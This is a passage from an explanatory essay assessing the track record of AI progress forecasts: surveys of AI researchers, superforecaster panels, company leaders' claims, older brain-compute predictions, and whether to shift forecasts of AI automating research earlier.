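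Forecasts outside the benchmarks were more mixed. Respondents thought it more likely than not that OpenAI would raise its risk ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously, and it did. They gave only a 30% chance that it would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, but it did. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

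The survey's respondents were furthest off on revenue. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey had given them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the correct figure was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents had assumed that revenue would double or triple in a year, but tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for less than a quarter of the gap. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, which was 4.8-fold.

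### Surveys of AI researchers

In 2016 Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, from folding laundry to writing a bestselling novel. Scott Alexander graded their answers after ChatGPT came out and found them remarkably good. By his count, the median forecast was too late for six milestones, too early for another six, and exactly right for others, such as writing a good high school history essay, which AI did in 2023.

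Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with about 740 researchers, most of them new. This time AI had reached nine milestones early and none late. ChatGPT, released about three months after the survey, achieved five that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years. The researchers also gave future dates for things AI had already done. For example, they expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027, although a program had beaten a champion of that tournament in 2019.

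The count of nine milestones early and none late is weak evidence of bias, because none of the researchers' median dates had passed when Alexander graded the survey, so no milestone could yet have been late. A fairer test is to count the milestones AI reached before the dates by which researchers gave them a 10% chance. If the forecasts were well calibrated, AI would reach about three of the 32 that early, and it had already reached eight. The researchers still clearly underestimated AI progress, although a single product accounts for much of the gap.

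Alexander suspects that many respondents had no real model of AI progress and gave a number of years that sounded reasonable. Between the two surveys, six years apart, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years further into the future. Forecasters can reasonably push a date back somewhat when time passes without the milestone being reached, but that can't explain why they gave later dates for milestones AI had already reached.

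Forecasts for mathematics, by contrast, moved earlier, but not by enough. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 they said 2037. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems. Todd reports that in another survey, in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers gave a median forecast of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem of the Millennium Prize kind. AI did so less than two years after the survey, about 28 years earlier than forecast.

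### Company leaders

Heads of AI companies see unreleased models, but they also raise money on the promise of progress. The table lists claims from several of them and from two of the companies.

| Who | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, 2024 | AI probably smarter than any single human in 2025 | Mostly false |
| Dario Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code in three to six months | False by September 2025 |
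| Sam Altman | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Graded as missed |
| Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, 2025 | World-class AI mathematicians likely within a year | Roughly right, perhaps a few months late |
| OpenAI, 2025 | AI capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 | Far too cautious |
| Elon Musk, 2025 | Digital superintelligence by the end of 2026 "for sure" | Not by early December 2026 |
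| Anthropic, 2025 | AI that matches Nobel Prize winners in most fields in late 2026 or early 2027 | Still open |

Most of these come from *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly collection that grades claims by public figures and others. It found that predictions about 2025 mostly overestimated AI. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) reported worse results, with one hit in five settled predictions by September 2026.

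Neither collection measures how accurate company leaders usually are. The ledger consists of the most attention-grabbing predictions, and one of its four misses is an old claim about radiologists by Geoffrey Hinton, who was not a company leader. *2025 in AI predictions* acknowledges that people who make striking short-term predictions tend to expect the most from AI.

Grading forecasts only as true or false also hides how far off their timing was. Amodei's claim about code had failed by September 2025, but by May 2026, about 14 months after he made it, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged. That is only one company, and still short of 90%. Aidan McLau, also in the collection, gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's "o-series" models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. His prediction was false, but AI solved one nine months after his deadline, so his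 timing was much closer than that of the researchers who said 2054.

Sceptics have a mixed record too. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, correctly predicted that no system would complete more than four of a set of hard tasks by the end of 2025, but he also called Schmidt's forecast about mathematics "pure fantasy".

### Todd's scoring

Todd published the broadest recent comparison in October 2026. He had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and he joined the LEAP panel that August. The table lists his forecasts beside other people's.

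| Question | Todd | Others | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | mostly lower | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% | lower on average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | about 3 hours | 3 hours by April |
| Work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | range included the result | about 4% | 5.7% |
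| AI company revenue, end of 2026 | $225 billion | superforecasters: $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic | those two reached $100 billion by July |
| AI solves a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027 | 7% | researchers' median date was 2054 | solved in September 2026 |
| GDP and employment | no large effect yet | mostly the same | no large effect yet |

Todd's figure for LiveCodeBench Pro is higher than the institute's 33%, perhaps because the benchmark's problems keep changing. His revenue forecast is the only one he thinks may have been too optimistic. Even AI 2027's revenue forecast was too low. It had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

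According to Todd, superforecasters and the general public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. He says someone would have done well by assuming that whatever the leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

He chose which questions to include and scored himself, and the conclusion suits him because critics had accused him of believing company hype. But he does report his own failures, and the forecasting institute wrote several of the questions. The ranking may also be out of date. In the spring of 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel gave slightly earlier dates than the experts, both for AGI (2047 versus 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100) and for an eight-hour time horizon.

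Forecasts can depend more on which group makes them than on when they are made. Around the start of 2025, the AI Digest's respondents expected AI to score 40% on FrontierMath by the end of that year. Eight months later, Todd predicted 32% for the end of 2026, and most of the LEAP panel expected even less. The later forecasts were lower even though the forecasters had more data and were giving AI another year to improve.

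Todd blames two mistakes. He didn't appreciate that after rising from 2% to 4%, a benchmark score may later rise from 10% to 20% in the same amount of time, rather than from 10% to 12%. He also set many of his early forecasts halfway between the slower trend from before 2024 and the faster one since, and progress continued at the faster pace. The second was arguably not a mistake, because nobody knew in early 2025 which trend would continue, and a forecast that gave both equal weight would be wrong either way.

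### Predictions from the twentieth century

A few much older forecasts still look reasonable. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, all estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and when computers would match it. AI Futures Project thinks this approach has a surprisingly good track record. It reports that Kurzweil and Legg each predicted around 2000 that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

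Moravec's record is weaker. In 1988 he predicted AGI in 2010, which was wrong, and in 1999 he used the same basic method to predict 2040. The late 2020s aren't over, so Kurzweil and Legg haven't yet been proved right.

People also remember the forecasts that came close and forget the rest. If 100 people in 2000 had each picked a year at random from the next 60, about five of them would have chosen 2027, 2028 or 2029. Finding two well-known people who predicted those years shows little unless we also know how many others made predictions and what they said. According to an old observation that Alexander calls Platt's Law, people put transformative AI about 30 years away whenever they make the forecast. Someone following that rule in 1998 would have predicted 2028, and would look prescient today without having learned anything about AI.

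Kurzweil and Legg deserve some credit for giving a reason that others could check. Computing power kept growing and AI improved as it grew, which is better evidence for their method than the dates they forecast.

### What the record supports for AI research

Forecasts of AC and SAR combine a prediction about AI's abilities with a judgement about what those abilities are worth in a real company. The record is much better on predicting abilities. General panels have usually predicted benchmark scores that were too low, and enthusiasts have been about right.

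Someone could forecast a benchmark score correctly and still be wrong about when AI will automate AI research. On RE-Bench, a score of 1 means that AI matches human experts. The best model's score was above 1 at the end of 2025, though it had been tested on only five of the seven tasks, and AI still hadn't automated AI research. Epoch AI notes that the benchmark's tasks are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code.

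Forecasters underestimated AI revenue, overestimated public concern, and correctly expected little effect on GDP and jobs so far. AC is more like revenue than GDP, because a single company can reach it without waiting for the rest of the economy to change. This is a reason to expect forecasters to predict AC too late as well, but not a strong one, since customers pay for AI that helps people long before it can replace them.

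The closest thing to a resolved case is how much AI speeds up research now, and estimates of that speedup have erred in both directions. The AI Futures Project's estimates for early 2025 were too high, as METR's first trial suggested. In 2026, both Greenblatt's forecast and the AI Futures Project's model were too low, if METR is right about Anthropic. Errors in opposite directions don't support correcting forecasts either way.

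The record also does not show whose long-range views are best. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the short-term questions and beliefs about long-term risks. In the survey for 2025, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than the others but were no more accurate. Lifland and Erdil disagree about timelines partly because they disagree about how much can be learned from benchmarks, so no benchmark result can settle their disagreement.

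### Correcting for past underestimates

Past forecasts of AI progress were too slow. Moving a new forecast earlier may therefore make it more accurate, unless the forecaster has already learned from those mistakes.

In the earlier example, AC needed 9.4 more doublings of the time horizon from April 2026. A forecaster who used the old doubling time of seven months would expect AC in autumn 2031. Correcting the doubling time to four months gives mid-2029. If she then shortens the wait by the same proportion again, reasoning that forecasters are always too slow, she gets early 2028. This second cut moves her date more than a year earlier without any new evidence.

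The LEAP experts' forecasts probably need a correction. Their median forecast for an eight-hour horizon implies a slowdown that the data don't show, and they have changed their minds only slightly. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, their average rating of AI's likely importance by 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters' rating rose about twice as much, from 7.50 to 7.89.

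Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts already use the faster trend, and the two men have moved their dates earlier three times in 2026. Todd says he had corrected his own mistakes by the end of 2025. Moving any of these forecasts earlier again requires a reason to think the dates are still too late, such as a source of progress that a model omits.

Forecasts that have already been settled also exaggerate the general bias toward underestimating progress, because when progress is fast, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong before its deadline, but one that is too high cannot. The LEAP experts' prediction of 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2030, for example, has already proved too low. If they had predicted 95%, nobody could show that it was too high until the end of 2030. Questions whose deadline has passed avoid this problem, and on the five benchmarks in the survey for 2025,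 the errors were modest and went in both directions.

FrontierMath scores, time horizons and revenue all rose faster than people expected after AI progress sped up in 2024, so many of the recent misses may reflect one mistake about one trend. If that trend slows, a forecaster who had corrected for the mistake twice would miss by more than one who had never corrected for it.
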